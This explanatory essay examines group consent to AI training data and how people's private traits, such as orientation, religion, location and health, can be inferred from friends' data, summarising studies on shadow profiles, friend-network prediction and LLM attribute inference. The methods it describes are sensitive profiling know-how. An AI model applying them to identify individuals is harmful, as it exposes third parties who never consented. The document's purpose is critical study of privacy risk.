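# Group Consent to AI Training Data and the People Inferred from Their Social Ties

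## What are individual consent and group consent to training data?

Developers train large AI models on web-scale training corpora, which are collections of text and images that automated programs have copied from much of the public web. These corpora contain what people have written about themselves and a great deal about their relatives, friends and colleagues. The data subject of a piece of data is the person it is about, who may not be the person who posted it.

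Individual consent is a person's own informed, voluntary and specific permission for a use of data. Group consent is permission given through a collective decision or by a representative body, and it purports to cover everyone in the group. Interest in group consent has grown because nobody can ask every data subject in a corpus of billions of items, and because one person's consent can expose information about someone else. Whether a group's decision could replace each person's consent depends on what individual consent does.

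### What consent does

Consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong someone. For example, walking into a house is a visit or a trespass depending on whether the occupant agreed. In *Limits of Individual Consent and Models of Distributed Consent*, Lovato, Allard and colleagues (2020) call this "moral magic", a phrase they borrow from the legal philosophers Heidi Hurd and Larry Alexander.

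Philosophers explain the effect of consent by splitting a right into a claim, which puts others under a duty, and a power to lift that duty by waiving the claim. Munch and Mainz, in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, apply the split to privacy. A woman who keeps a diary has a claim that others not read it. She can waive the claim by telling a friend the secret in it, or by handing the friend the diary and saying "go ahead". Either way, she waives only her own claim, and she has no power to waive her sister's claim that others not read her sister's diary.

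In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, Nir Eyal gives the general form of consent as A consenting to B's doing something to A, under a certain description. For training data, "to A" means that A's consent can lift only A's own claims, and "under a certain description" means that B may do only what the description covers.

Consent has this effect only under certain conditions. Lovato and colleagues list four:

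- the person has enough accurate information and understands the agreement;
- nobody coerces her;
- she agrees knowingly and intentionally;
- the agreement authorises a specific course of action.

Bioethicists add that she must have the mental capacity to decide, which rules out small children and unconscious patients.

Lovato and colleagues argue that online agreements do badly on all four conditions. Few users understand the legal text. Platforms offer their terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis to people who rely on them for their social lives. Users get so many requests that they click yes from habit, and the terms are broad enough to authorise almost anything. Broad terms are a bigger problem when the data is used to train AI. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) describe a voice actor who agrees to audiobook narration and whose recordings then let a model imitate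 the actor's voice endorsing a politician. They add that consent normally includes a right to withdraw, but the influence of one person's data on a finished model is very hard to remove without retraining it.

All of these are defects in the consent of people who at least saw a request, but most people in a web-scale corpus were never asked.

### From web page to model

DataComp CommonPool, which a research team released in April 2023, is a dataset of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs for training models that connect pictures with text. It is a good example because its curators published how they made it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of the dataset and describes how the curators built it.

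The curators built the dataset from web snapshots taken between 2014 and 2022 by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web. They extracted each image's address and its alt-text, the short description that web authors attach for people who cannot see the picture. They downloaded 16.8 billion images, discarded those that automatic filters flagged as sexual or toxic, ran a face detector over the rest and removed duplicates. They then released a table of image addresses and captions. To train a model, a user runs a script that downloads the images from the original sites and blurs the detected faces, unless the user turns blurring off. By the time of the audit, users had downloaded the dataset more than two million times.

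Text corpora go through much the same process. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes a pipeline that used crude quality filters and the removal of duplicates to cut 252.6 billion web documents to 9.7 billion. For *CuraWeb* (2026), deleting exact copies reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and a blocklist of spam and adult sites removed another 2.3 billion. These filters select for usable prose, regardless of whether the people in a document agreed to anything. Some developers add a privacy step. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), for example, describes software that detects and anonymises personal identifiers. Such software can catch a phone number, but it is less obvious how it would catch "my brother starts his second round of chemotherapy on Monday". That sentence contains no identifier, yet anyone who knows the writer can still tell who is ill.

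Arguments about consent go wrong when they confuse the different people in this pipeline. If a wedding photograph is used as training data, a guest in the picture is a data subject. The photographer who puts it on a portfolio page is the uploader, the company that runs the website is the site host, and the researcher who adds the picture's address to a table is the dataset curator. Years later, an employer may use software built on the resulting model to rank job applicants. Each applicant is then a model subject, a term Hong and colleagues take from earlier work for a person about whom a model makes decisions. The guest and the applicant may be the same person or strangers.

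The existing ways to refuse are mostly available to uploaders and site hosts, who can attach copyright notices and watermarks, forbid scraping in a site's terms of service, or post a file of instructions for crawlers. Curators often disregard even these. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) examined the fifty web domains that supply the most CommonPool images and found that 60% of the samples came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping. The wedding guest has no comparable way to refuse. The platform that distributes CommonPool offers a tool for finding and removing one's own information, but people have to know the information is there to use it.

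Public opinion research has the same gap. In the survey behind *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 90% of the public and 64% of AI practitioners opposed training on public data without explicit consent. But the question was about copyright holders' consent, and a guest who appears in someone else's photograph does not hold the copyright in it.

### Third parties in CommonPool

Hong and colleagues examined a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million samples. A keyword search for resumes returned 3,770 candidates. Of the 3,634 they could still download, 805 showed a legible and apparently genuine resume or cover letter. For 168 of those, they found a public profile or news item that matched the document on at least three details, such as job title, city and graduation year. Scaling those 168 to the whole dataset gives an estimate of between 136,000 and 200,000 images. The true number of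 resumes is probably much higher, since the keyword search misses some documents and the count excludes people without a findable public profile.

The resumes also describe people other than the applicant. Hong and colleagues found contact details for references, the name of an applicant's father and the birth dates of applicants' children. The applicants presumably meant their resumes for employers. The references had agreed, at most, to take a call from an employer, and the children hadn't agreed to anything. So even a curator who got permission from every applicant would have had it from only some of the people in the documents.

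The problem is larger for faces. The auditors ran a second, commercial face detector on 100,000 random images, and it detected faces in 1,445 images where the curators' detector had found none. They checked these by hand and confirmed human faces in 854. That rate implies that the blurring misses faces in 100 to 119 million images in the full dataset. Most of these faces are tiny, and recognising someone from the face alone would often be hard. But 52 of the 854 images came with a name, and 48 showed a child. Blurring a face also doesn't remove the person's name from the caption.

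Hong and colleagues call getting individual consent after the fact "nearly impossible", because whoever holds the data often doesn't know who the people in it are and has no way to reach them. That seems right, at least for a dataset of this size.

### Disclosure and inference

The items in the audit are cases of disclosure, in which somebody stated or showed a fact about another person. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) gives an example. Alice and Bob both allow their email provider to analyse their messages, and Alice writes to Bob about Carol. The provider learns a good deal about Carol, although she did not consent to the analysis.

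Inference differs from disclosure because an observer works out a fact that nobody has stated. Ana, an invented person, has no online accounts but has ten friends who post freely. If one of them writes that Ana has moved to Lisbon, that is disclosure. If no one ever mentions her politics, but eight of the ten post in support of the same party and several make it plain that she is their friend, an observer can guess how she votes. How often such guesses are right is an empirical question. This matters for consent because no single post contained the fact, so no single friend could have withheld it.

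Some inferences are certain. In Munch and Mainz's main example, Peter announces online that he has a genetic disposition to heart disease, which means his identical twin Carl must have it too. Most inferences are statistical, such as a guess at someone's vote from the type of car he drives. A person who reveals both his car and his vote supplies a fact about himself and also helps establish a pattern that an observer can apply to every other driver of that car. A training corpus gathers both kinds of contribution, so both strangers' posts and her friends' posts affect what can be inferred about Ana.

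*Privacy Dependencies* (Barocas and Levy, 2020) describes three ways one person's data can reveal information about another: through ties, similarities or differences between them. Natalie Ram's 2022 review in the online law journal Jotwell sets out the subtypes, most of which fit Ana easily.

Ana's *ties* may expose her when a friend passes on information about her directly or catches her in the background of a picture of someone else. An unknown face may be identified as Ana's because a known friend is standing next to it. An investigator may also start watching her because of the friendship itself.

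An observer who knows only Ana's age, occupation and district can use *similarities* to infer more about her, by assuming that she resembles people who share those traits and have revealed more about themselves. Insurers have long made such inferences.

*Differences* are the most unusual of the three because they require neither a prior connection nor a resemblance. If nine of an office's ten employees say publicly that they did not write an anonymous complaint, they expose the tenth as its author without mentioning her. Where nearly everyone has a profile, not having one can look suspicious. Ana can do little about this, and trying harder to hide may make her more conspicuous.

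Barocas and Levy classify guesses from "the company you keep" as similarity-based, because they rely on friends being alike. For group consent, it is more useful to define tie-based inference more widely, as learning something about a person from data about people she has ties with. This includes the guess about Ana's vote. Similarity-based inference then means learning something about her from strangers who share some of her known features. Ten friends could in principle meet and agree on what to post, but the thousands of strangers who share Ana's age and job could not, and they do not know that they form a set.

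### Group consent and what it might replace

*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) defines collective consent as a decision by a representative group, on behalf of a wider population, about whether a use of data may go ahead and on what conditions. In other forms of group consent, the members vote, or an existing body such as a union or a tribal government decides. In each case, the decision covers people who have not personally said yes. Separate individual permissions, however many there are, do not amount to group consent, because each covers only the person who gave it.

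How the group is defined therefore affects who counts as an outsider. If Ana's ten friends form a cooperative and vote to license their posts, she is an outsider who neither joined the group nor gave individual consent. If a panel decides for everyone in her country, its decision purports to cover her, although she never joined anything.

Kyi and colleagues base their case largely on the failures of individual consent. They argue that it is often infeasible and seldom informed, and that the harms of data use tend to fall on many people together. These are good reasons to want an alternative, but they don't establish what a group's decision would achieve. To "replace" individual consent with group consent can also mean at least three things.

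In the moral sense, the group's consent would release a developer from a duty it owes to Ana, just as her own consent would. This is the most demanding sense because the claim is Ana's, so someone has to explain how the group gained the power to waive it. In medicine, a proxy can consent for a patient who lacks the capacity to decide, but Ana has that capacity and nobody has asked her. A prior question is whether anyone wrongs her at all. Munch and Mainz argue that sharing facts about oneself does not violate other people's privacy rights, except perhaps in special cases such as the twins'. If they are right, Ana's friends have not violated hers. But their argument leaves open whether a developer wrongs Ana by collecting what her friends shared and drawing conclusions about her.

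In the narrower legal sense, group consent means that the group's decision would satisfy whatever a statute requires. A use of data can be legal but morally wrong, or illegal but morally acceptable. European data protection law already allows personal data to be used on grounds other than consent, and a legislature could declare a panel's vote sufficient without changing whether the use wronged Ana.

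In the remaining sense, the group's decision would help justify the use on some ground other than consent, such as a large public benefit or a fair procedure. Eyal, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a similar argument about organ donation. Some countries take organs from dead people who had not registered an objection. A defender of that policy can argue that the benefit to recipients outweighs the consent rights of the deceased, without claiming that everyone who stayed silent had agreed. A panel could reason the same way, perhaps correctly, about a medical model whose training data mentions people like Ana, but its decision would not mean that Ana had consented.

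## How much do a person's friends reveal about them?

An observer who guesses Ana's politics from her friends' posts assumes that people who know each other tend to be alike. The guess's accuracy depends on how alike they are in the trait being guessed and on how many of her friends the observer can identify. Researchers studied both factors before large language models came into wide use, mostly with data from Facebook, Twitter and Friendster, an earlier social network. Some of the guesses they tested were fairly good, and others were no better than chance.

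### Homophily and monophily

Connected people tend to share attributes, a pattern called homophily. It arises partly because many people prefer friends like themselves, and partly because people mostly meet others from the same school, neighbourhood or workplace.

*Bias and variance in the social structure of gender* (Altenburger and Ugander, 2017) measures homophily as the share of a group's friendships that are with other members of the group. Interpreting that share requires comparing it with the group's share of the population. At Amherst College, women were half of the students in the data, and 55% of their friendships were with other women. This homophily was so weak that a student's friends were a poor guide to the student's gender.

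How much friends resemble each other in other traits varies a good deal. *Measure of Node Similarity in Multilayer Networks* (2016) compares people who phoned, texted or spent time near each other. They were no more alike in conscientiousness, agreeableness or neuroticism than would be expected by chance, and only slightly alike in extraversion. They were more alike in socio-demographic traits, behaviour and attitudes, which are closer to what an insurer or a government would want to know about Ana.

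Any regular pattern in who befriends whom can make friends' data informative, even a tendency to befriend people unlike oneself. In the Friendster data, for example, straight women were more likely to be friends with men, according to Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*. An observer who knows this can treat a woman's many male friends as weak evidence that she is straight.

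Monophily is a less obvious pattern, in which a person's friends resemble one another but not necessarily the person. Altenburger and Ugander studied the Facebook networks of 97 American colleges as they stood in September 2005, and found students whose friends were overwhelmingly of one gender, whatever the student's own. Some such students would turn up by chance, but in all 97 networks the gender mix of friends varied more from student to student than chance could explain. If 80% of Bruno's known friends are women, anyone else on his friend list is probably a woman too, and Bruno's own gender has little to do with it. Ana can therefore resemble Bruno's other friends without resembling Bruno.

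To see whether this helps with prediction, Altenburger and Ugander hid the gender of some students and tried to recover it. One method took a vote among a student's friends, whom they describe as "the company you keep". Another took a vote among the friends of those friends, "the company you're kept in", and did considerably better across the colleges. When they simulated networks with monophily but no homophily, the vote among friends had no predictive power, while the vote among friends of friends still worked well.

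This matters for any scheme that relies on the consent of Ana's friends. She has ten friends, and if each of them has a hundred others, up to a thousand friends of friends hold information that bears on her, most of whom she has probably never met.

### A calculation for Ana

A simple version of the inference uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence. It works with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

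posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LR₁₀

The prior odds are the odds the observer gives that Ana has the trait before looking at her friends. Each of her ten friends has a likelihood ratio (LR), which is the chance of seeing what the observer sees in that friend if Ana has the trait, divided by the chance if she doesn't.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 4% of people belong to a small religious community, so the prior odds that Ana belongs are 0.04/0.96, or 1 to 24. If she belongs, each of her friends has a 20% chance of belonging too. If she doesn't, the chance is 3%. A friend who belongs then multiplies the odds that Ana does by 0.20/0.03, or about 6.7, and a friend who doesn't belong multiplies them by 0.80/0.97, or about 0.82.

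Three of Ana's ten friends belong to the group. Each of these three multiplies the odds that Ana belongs by 6.7, and each of the other seven multiplies them by 0.82. Together they multiply the odds by about 77, which turns odds of 1 to 24 into odds of 3.2 to 1. The observer now puts the probability that Ana belongs at 76%, although she has disclosed nothing and most of her friends are not members.

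The estimate changes quickly when friends withdraw their data:

| Friends the observer can see | Odds that Ana belongs | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 who belong, 7 who don't | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 2 who belong, 7 who don't | 0.48 to 1 | 32% |
| 1 who belongs, 7 who don't | 0.07 to 1 | 7% |
| none who belong, 7 who don't | 0.01 to 1 | 1% |
| 3 who belong, 6 who don't | 3.9 to 1 | 80% |

One withdrawal by the right friend takes the estimate from probable to doubtful, and a second takes it most of the way back to the base rate. But the last row shows a withdrawal that hurts Ana. If a friend outside the community withdraws, the observer loses a piece of evidence against her membership, and the estimate goes up. So a friend who wants to protect Ana has to know which way his own data points, and he may not know that she has the trait. (The table also assumes that withdrawing is uninformative.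 If members of the community were known to withdraw more often than other people, the gap in the data would itself be a clue.)

The calculation treats the ten friends as independent pieces of evidence, which overstates the observer's certainty. Suppose the three friends who belong are siblings, and that siblings always share a religion. Once the observer knows about the first, the other two add nothing, so the three together should count as one factor of 6.7. The correct estimate is then 7%, not the 76% the observer got by multiplying three times. Real friends' religions are correlated, though less strongly than in this example. The same problem affects the seven who don't belong, so counting everyone separately can make an observer overconfident in either direction.

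The 20% and 3% figures come from strangers who have revealed both their religion and their friends, so Ana's friends would barely change these figures by withdrawing their data.

### Finding out who a non-member knows

In the calculation, the observer already had a list of Ana's friends. Ana has no accounts and never gave anyone one, but her friends can each supply part of it. infoDOCKET's *New Research* (2012) describes the "friend-finder" tools Facebook used to ask new members for all their email contacts, including people who were not on Facebook.

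Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, asked whether a platform could also work out which non-members know each other. Nobody has a complete map of who knows whom, so they used the Facebook networks of students at five American universities and treated each as an entire society. They labelled some students non-members and hid the friendships between them. They varied the share of students who were members and the share of members who uploaded their contacts. They also tried five models of how membership spreads, ranging from friends recruiting friends to people joining at random.

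The task was then to predict whether two non-members with at least one member friend in common were friends themselves. The predictions used only the shape of the network, such as how many friends the two shared and how closely their member friends were connected to one another. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was trained on four of the universities and made predictions for the fifth.

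The method's predictions were considerably better than random guessing. They generally improved as more people joined and more members uploaded their contacts, but how membership spread made little difference. They were worse when it was trained on the Caltech network, which was the smallest of the five and had an unusual structure. A real platform would also know its members' ages, locations and message patterns, so it could probably do better.

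Two of Horvát and colleagues' assumptions could work in the other direction. They assume that non-members have the same kind of social life as members, and that email contacts form the same kind of network as Facebook friendships. They give reasons for both, but they had no data on non-members. If the assumptions hold even roughly, a platform could guess that Ana and another non-member know each other, though neither has told it anything. Katharina Zweig, one of the researchers, said in the infoDOCKET piece that users had agreed to a platform's privacy terms, but non-members "have no such agreement".

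### Private traits of people outside the network

A shadow profile is a set of facts inferred about someone who did not supply them, often someone who doesn't use the service. In *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014) tested whether Friendster could have built such profiles of sexual orientation. They used an Internet Archive copy of the site with 3,431,335 public profiles and about 11 million friendships. They defined orientation crudely, by combining a user's gender with the genders the user wanted to date.

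Their first experiment concerned members who kept their orientation private. They took about a million users who had stated an interest, hid the answers of a random portion, and trained a random forest on the rest. The model used each person's age, gender and relationship status where visible, and counts of the orientations and other traits of people up to three steps away in the network.

The results differed sharply between groups. Lesbian women made up 2% of these users. Up to 60% of the women whom the method labelled lesbian were lesbian (its precision), but it found only 2% to 4% of all lesbian women (its recall). At the highest precision and recall, if 1,000 lesbian women on a network hid their orientation, the method would find 40 of them and wrongly label about 27 other people as lesbian.

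Press coverage missed this distinction. Gizmodo reported that algorithms could predict sexual orientation from the Friendster data "with an accuracy of 60 percent", but no single accuracy figure can describe a method that finds so few of the people in one of its groups. The method harms people in two different ways, by revealing a secret about the 40 women and by giving the 27 other people a false label that they may never learn about.

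Sarigol and colleagues also measured how much privacy each group lost when other people disclosed their orientation. They scored the predictions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They then calculated how fast the score rose with the share of users who disclosed their orientation, a slope they call the privacy leak factor. It was 0.24 for gay men, 0.02 for straight men and about 0.02 for lesbian women. The same increase in disclosure by others therefore improved predictions about gay men twelve times as much as predictions about straight men.

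The second experiment is closer to Ana's situation. Friendster numbered its accounts in the order people joined, so Sarigol and colleagues could reconstruct the network at an earlier size and treat everyone who joined later as a non-user. They trained the method on the members at that point, then applied it to the later members, using only what existing members' contact lists would have revealed.

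Predictions about these non-users improved as the network grew. The overall leak factor, now measured against the size of the network, was 0.12 when half of the members shared their contacts and 0.16 when 90% did. The ranking of the groups also changed. Bisexual women had the highest factor, between 0.30 and 0.35, gay men had about 0.10, and lesbian women had one indistinguishable from zero. Neither experiment therefore shows that one particular minority is always the most exposed.

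In one set of runs, with 60% of people inside the network and 90% of those sharing contacts, the method correctly classified 52% of the non-users who had at least one friend inside. Always guessing "straight man" might have done nearly as well, since straight men made up 47% of the users in the first experiment. The success rate was higher for non-users with more friends inside and for those whose friends were well connected.

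In *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, Garcia (2017) returned to the subject with data from a defunct social network and added relationship status. He found that network size and contact sharing multiply each other's effect. Simple arithmetic suggests why. A platform learns of Ana's tie to a friend when that friend is a member and has uploaded his contacts. If half of her ten friends are members and half of those upload, the platform learns of two or three ties on average. If both shares rise to 90%, it learns of about eight.

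The evidence on this trait is limited, though. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, a systematic review, lists seven studies that inferred sexual orientation from digital records, and only two of them used network data.

### Where non-users live

The Friendster studies used data from a defunct network and had to assume which members shared their contacts. *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network* (Garcia, Goel and colleagues, 2018) tried to fix both problems with data from Twitter while it was in active use. The researchers drew a random sample of 1,017 users and collected 68,447 contacts whom those users had mentioned at least four times. For each user, they discarded contacts who had joined Twitter after the user did. They kept the rest only if they had posted from Twitter's phone app, which the researchers took as a sign that a contact had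 shared an address book.

The rule predicted that a user's city was the most common city among those earlier contacts. Its median error was 68.7 kilometres, compared with 6,308.9 for a rule that used randomly chosen users. It predicted the correct city 32% of the time, while the random rule almost never did. Prediction errors based on contacts were smaller for people with more contacts already on Twitter.

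This comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The random users came from all over the world, so an observer who knew only a person's country would also have easily outperformed guesses based on them. A better comparison is with methods that use full information about a user, for which Garcia and colleagues put the typical error at between 28.3 and 57.2 kilometres. By that standard, a guess from friends alone is still quite good.

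They had much less success predicting the short biographies that users write about themselves. They turned each biography into a numerical summary of its content, then predicted a person's summary by averaging those of their contacts. Over the whole sample, this did no better than averaging the summaries of random users. It worked only for people with more contacts than average. Apparently, friends are more likely to live in the same city than to describe themselves in the same way.

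Later work on movement also suggests that friendship itself carries information about location. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reviews a comparison of how well data from friends and non-friends helps predict where a person will go next. Friends' past movements added a good deal to what the person's own history revealed, while those of non-friends who had been in the same places added little. Most of the gain from friends depended on how much the places they visited overlapped with the person's own.

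The non-users in the Friendster and Twitter studies all joined eventually, so the researchers could check their predictions. People who never join may be harder to predict, or may just have fewer friends online. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a proper test would need real non-users to volunteer their data.

These studies also don't show that any platform has built shadow profiles of this kind. Sarigol and colleagues describe a 2013 bug which revealed that Facebook had been storing phone numbers and email addresses from other people's contact lists. Garcia, in *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks*, says the bug exposed the private information of 6 million users. But friends had disclosed those contact details by uploading them, while the studies concern facts that nobody uploaded.

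### What the "95%" figure measures

Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2019) report in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* that 95% of the potential accuracy in predicting a person is available from their social ties alone. This figure is a share of the potential accuracy, not the accuracy with which friends' posts reveal a person's private traits.

Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell collected about 31 million posts from 13,905 Twitter users, in groups built around 927 people and the 15 accounts that each of them mentioned most. They asked how well an ideal algorithm could predict the next word that one of the 927 would write. To find out, they first estimated the entropy of the person's text, which is the average uncertainty about the next word, in bits:

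entropy ≈ N log₂ N / (Λ₁ + Λ₂ + … + Λ_N)

N is the number of words in the text. For each position, Λ is the length of the shortest run of words starting there that has not appeared earlier. Someone who often repeats phrases has long runs and therefore low entropy. To measure what friends reveal, one checks whether each run appeared earlier in the friends' posts instead of the person's own.

Fano's inequality, a standard result, then converts the entropy into an upper limit on how often any algorithm could guess the next word correctly. The limit averaged about 53% with a person's own past posts, and it reached the same level with the posts of eight or nine contacts and none of the person's own. It kept rising with more contacts, up to the 15 in the data, though each one added less than the last. Friends' posts evidently overlap, which is also why Ana's observer should not treat ten friends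 as ten independent sources of evidence.

Bagrow and colleagues fitted a curve and extended it beyond 15 contacts. With unlimited contacts, the limit came to 60.8% without the person's own posts and 64.0% with them. The 95% figure is 60.8% divided by 64.0%.

So even a perfect algorithm with access to everything would get more than a third of the words wrong. Much of what it got right would have nothing to do with the person, because English is repetitive and people on Twitter discuss the same news. When the researchers replaced the real contacts with random users, or with random posts from the same hours, as controls, the limit on accuracy still reached 51.2%. By the same division, strangers' posts account for 80% of the potential accuracy.

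A fairer summary starts from the strangers' 51.2%. The contacts' posts add 9.6 percentage points, and the person's own posts add another 3.2. By this measure, contacts alone provide about three quarters of the predictability that goes beyond common language and current events. This is still notable, and it supports the general claim that staying silent protects a person less than one might expect. But the result concerns words, and the researchers did not try to infer anyone's religion or illness.

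Garcia and colleagues cite a 2017 study by David Jurgens, Yulia Tsvetkov and Dan Jurafsky that inferred attributes of Twitter users from text written only by their contacts. Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell suggest that someone could train a language model on text written by a person's contacts and use it to estimate how likely that person is to make various political statements, though they didn't test this.

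The percentages also depend on how researchers set up the measurement. Xu and colleagues describe similar limits for other behaviour. One well-known study put the limit for predicting people's movements at about 93%, but a later one found that it falls markedly with finer measurements of place and time. For web browsing, the limit was between 80% and 90% when researchers recorded the site where a person spent the most time in each interval, and between 50% and 70% when they recorded only which sites the person visited. There is little reason to think the limits for Twitter posts are more stable.

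Finally, all 927 people were active on Twitter, and their contacts addressed some posts to them. Someone who had never joined would have received no such posts. Bagrow and colleagues found that contacts who often mentioned a person revealed more about that person's future words, but how often the person mentioned the contact made almost no difference. Ana's exposure would therefore depend more on how much her friends write to or about her than on how much she writes to them.

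### After a person leaves

The 95% figure could suggest that deleting an account achieves almost nothing. In *Privacy Shadow*, Brugere and Berger-Wolf (2020) tested how long a person stays predictable after their data stops. Their main example used listening records from Last.fm, a social network for music, divided into 85-day steps. They simulated a user leaving at a certain step, kept a record of the user's 20 nearest neighbours (the people with the most similar listening habits), and predicted the user's later taste in music from what those neighbours went on to play. The neighbours need not have been friends, so the experiment tests inference from similar habits more than inference from social ties.

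On average, a user's neighbours lost their advantage after three steps, or about eight months. By then, they predicted the user's taste no better than a method that ignored the network and sampled artists by general popularity. But for about a quarter of users, neighbours did no better than that baseline even at the start, and for more than a quarter, they did better for as long as the data lasted.

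## What can models trained on the web infer about people from their ties?

The Friendster and Twitter studies needed a list of who knows whom. A large language model has no such list, but much of its training text is people writing about one another. It can produce a fact about Ana in three ways. It can repeat a statement about her that it memorised in training. It can draw on general patterns learned from millions of other people, such as how a person's politics correlate with their friends'. It can also apply those patterns to material that someone supplies after training, such as a group chat, search results or a mailbox.

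### Would removing data from training help?

Suppose one of Ana's friends writes on a public blog that Ana has epilepsy. If a model memorises the sentence, a stranger who asks about Ana by name may get her diagnosis. A developer can prevent this by removing the blog page, and any other page that states the diagnosis, before training. The friend's consent matters a great deal here because, if he refuses and nobody else has mentioned the epilepsy, the model can't memorise it.

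General patterns are much harder to affect because, like the 20% and 3% in the earlier calculation, they come almost entirely from strangers' data. A model can learn from medical websites and patients' forums which habits and medicines are associated with epilepsy. But to infer anything about Ana in particular, it also needs some facts about her. If it could only have got those facts by memorising her friends' posts, removing the posts stops the inference.

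Keeping people's data out of training doesn't protect them when someone supplies the facts later. A colleague could paste a group chat into a chatbot and ask what is wrong with Ana. A model trained without any text by or about Ana or her friends might still give a good answer. People do share this kind of material. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of real chatbot conversations, including one in which a journalist shared WhatsApp messages containing other people's information to get help with an article.

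A model with a search tool can also find personal details online. In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) show that ChatGPT's deep research feature, which searches the web at length, found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment in a page's HTML code. Such details can matter because websites use them in password-recovery questions.

| How the model gets the fact | Removing pages that mention Ana from training | Removing her friends' posts from training |
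|---|---|---|
| It memorised a statement about her | Stops it, if every copy goes | Stops it only if the statement was in those posts |
| It learned a general pattern | Almost no effect on the pattern | Almost no effect on the pattern |
| Someone supplies new material | No effect | No effect |

According to Mireshghallah and Li, by September 2025 all the major chatbot providers also trained on consumers' conversations by default, at least for free accounts, unless users opted out. A friend who asks a chatbot how to support Ana after a seizure may put her diagnosis into the next model's training data, and only he can opt out.

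Little research on AI privacy has studied inference. Mireshghallah and Li classified 1,322 AI privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with cryptographic protection for users' chats. Fewer than 8% dealt with inference, leaks through AI agents or the gathering of scattered public facts.

### Guessing traits from a person's own posts

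Work on attribute inference with large language models began with *Beyond Memorization* (2024), by Robin Staab and colleagues. As Khan, He and colleagues recount in *GraphProfiler* (2026), that paper showed that a language model could infer traits such as location, income and education from a person's posts in a single pass, even if the person had never stated them. For example, someone who mentions part-time work, the rent and a university deadline in three separate posts reveals a lot about their age and income.

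Khan and colleagues built GraphProfiler to find out which posts make such guesses possible. The system turns a user's posts into a graph of entities and their relationships, and links every item to the post it came from. A language model then searches the graph for evidence about one trait at a time and cites the items it used.

They tested GraphProfiler on two datasets. The first was SynthPAI, a set of invented users introduced in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024). GraphProfiler got 86.7% of 700 labels right, covering 269 users and eight traits, while Staab and colleagues' simpler method got 88.7%. The second was PANDORA, which consists of real Reddit comments. GraphProfiler had to guess only age and sex in this test, for 208 users with 93,591 comments in total, and it was right 84.6% of the time. On the 143 users whom every method in the comparison could process,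 the simpler method did clearly better, at 94.8% against 85.3%. GraphProfiler's advantage is that it records which posts revealed the user's traits.

These percentages somewhat overstate how well the methods infer these traits. An age range counted as correct if it contained the true age, and a location could count if it was right but less precise than the label. For sex, random guessing would be right about half the time. But all the methods ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current models would probably do better.

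The typical PANDORA prediction cited only about 3% of a user's comments. A model given only those comments still predicted 51.9% of the traits correctly, compared with 7.5% when given the same number of random comments. So a person may be able to hide a trait by editing only a handful of posts. If Ana's friends wrote the revealing posts, she would have to persuade them to make the edits, and they would first have to work out which posts to change.

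Photographs add further clues. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Your Posts Reveal*, built a benchmark of 50 invented users with 500 posts and 1,569 images, modelled on patterns they had found in 318 real Instagram and Rednote accounts. The users leak 781 private attributes in all. Only 8% of these are explicit, and 63.4% emerge only when an observer combines several posts. (These shares reflect how the researchers designed the benchmark, so they don't show how often real users leak information this way.)

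Counting right and wrong answers would treat a user's city and her exact address as equal successes. Peng and colleagues therefore use an exposure score:

exposure = (g₁s₁ + g₂s₂ + … ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … )

For each leaked attribute, g runs from 0 for a wrong answer to 1 for a fully specific correct one, and s is the attribute's sensitivity, from 1 to 5. Suppose a user leaks her home address (sensitivity 5) and her favourite sport (sensitivity 1). If a model infers the right sport but only the right city, g for the address might be 0.4. The model would then score (0.4 × 5 + 1 × 1)/6, or 0.5, whereas it would get full marks under a simple count.

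Their own system, Argus, forms a hypothesis, such as that the user lives near a certain station, then checks it against other posts and web or map searches. It scored 0.55, compared with 0.44 for the best alternative, and gained most on attributes that required combining posts. This is relevant to Ana because facts about her are likely to be scattered across ten people's accounts, but the benchmark only tested combining clues within one account.

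### Guessing traits from a network

Other models use ties directly. A graph neural network represents each person in a network as a list of numbers, then repeatedly updates each list by mixing in the lists of the people that person is tied to. After two rounds, Ana's list reflects her friends and her friends' friends. Developers increasingly use a language model to produce the starting lists from what each person has written.

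*Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether adding language models to graph neural networks makes private facts easier to extract. The researchers combined six ways of processing text with seven kinds of graph network, then tested the 42 resulting configurations with six attacks on ten datasets. One attack predicts a person's label by a majority vote of their neighbours' labels, as Altenburger and Ugander did with students' gender. Another predicts whether two people are connected from how similar the model's outputs for them are.

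Both attacks generally worked better when a language model had processed the text. On one dataset, the researchers found that the language model had moved the numbers for connected pairs closer together and those for unconnected pairs further apart. An observer could use such differences to find out who Ana's friends are, provided she was in the network.

The audit is weaker evidence about how well these attacks work on people. The attack results that He and colleagues discuss in most detail come from citation networks, where the "neighbours" are academic papers. On the two social networks, language models helped little even with the intended task of sorting users into two classes. The best model raised accuracy from 63.7% to 67.7% on Instagram and from 60.0% to 62.8% on Reddit. On one citation network, accuracy rose from 55.4% to 72.3%.

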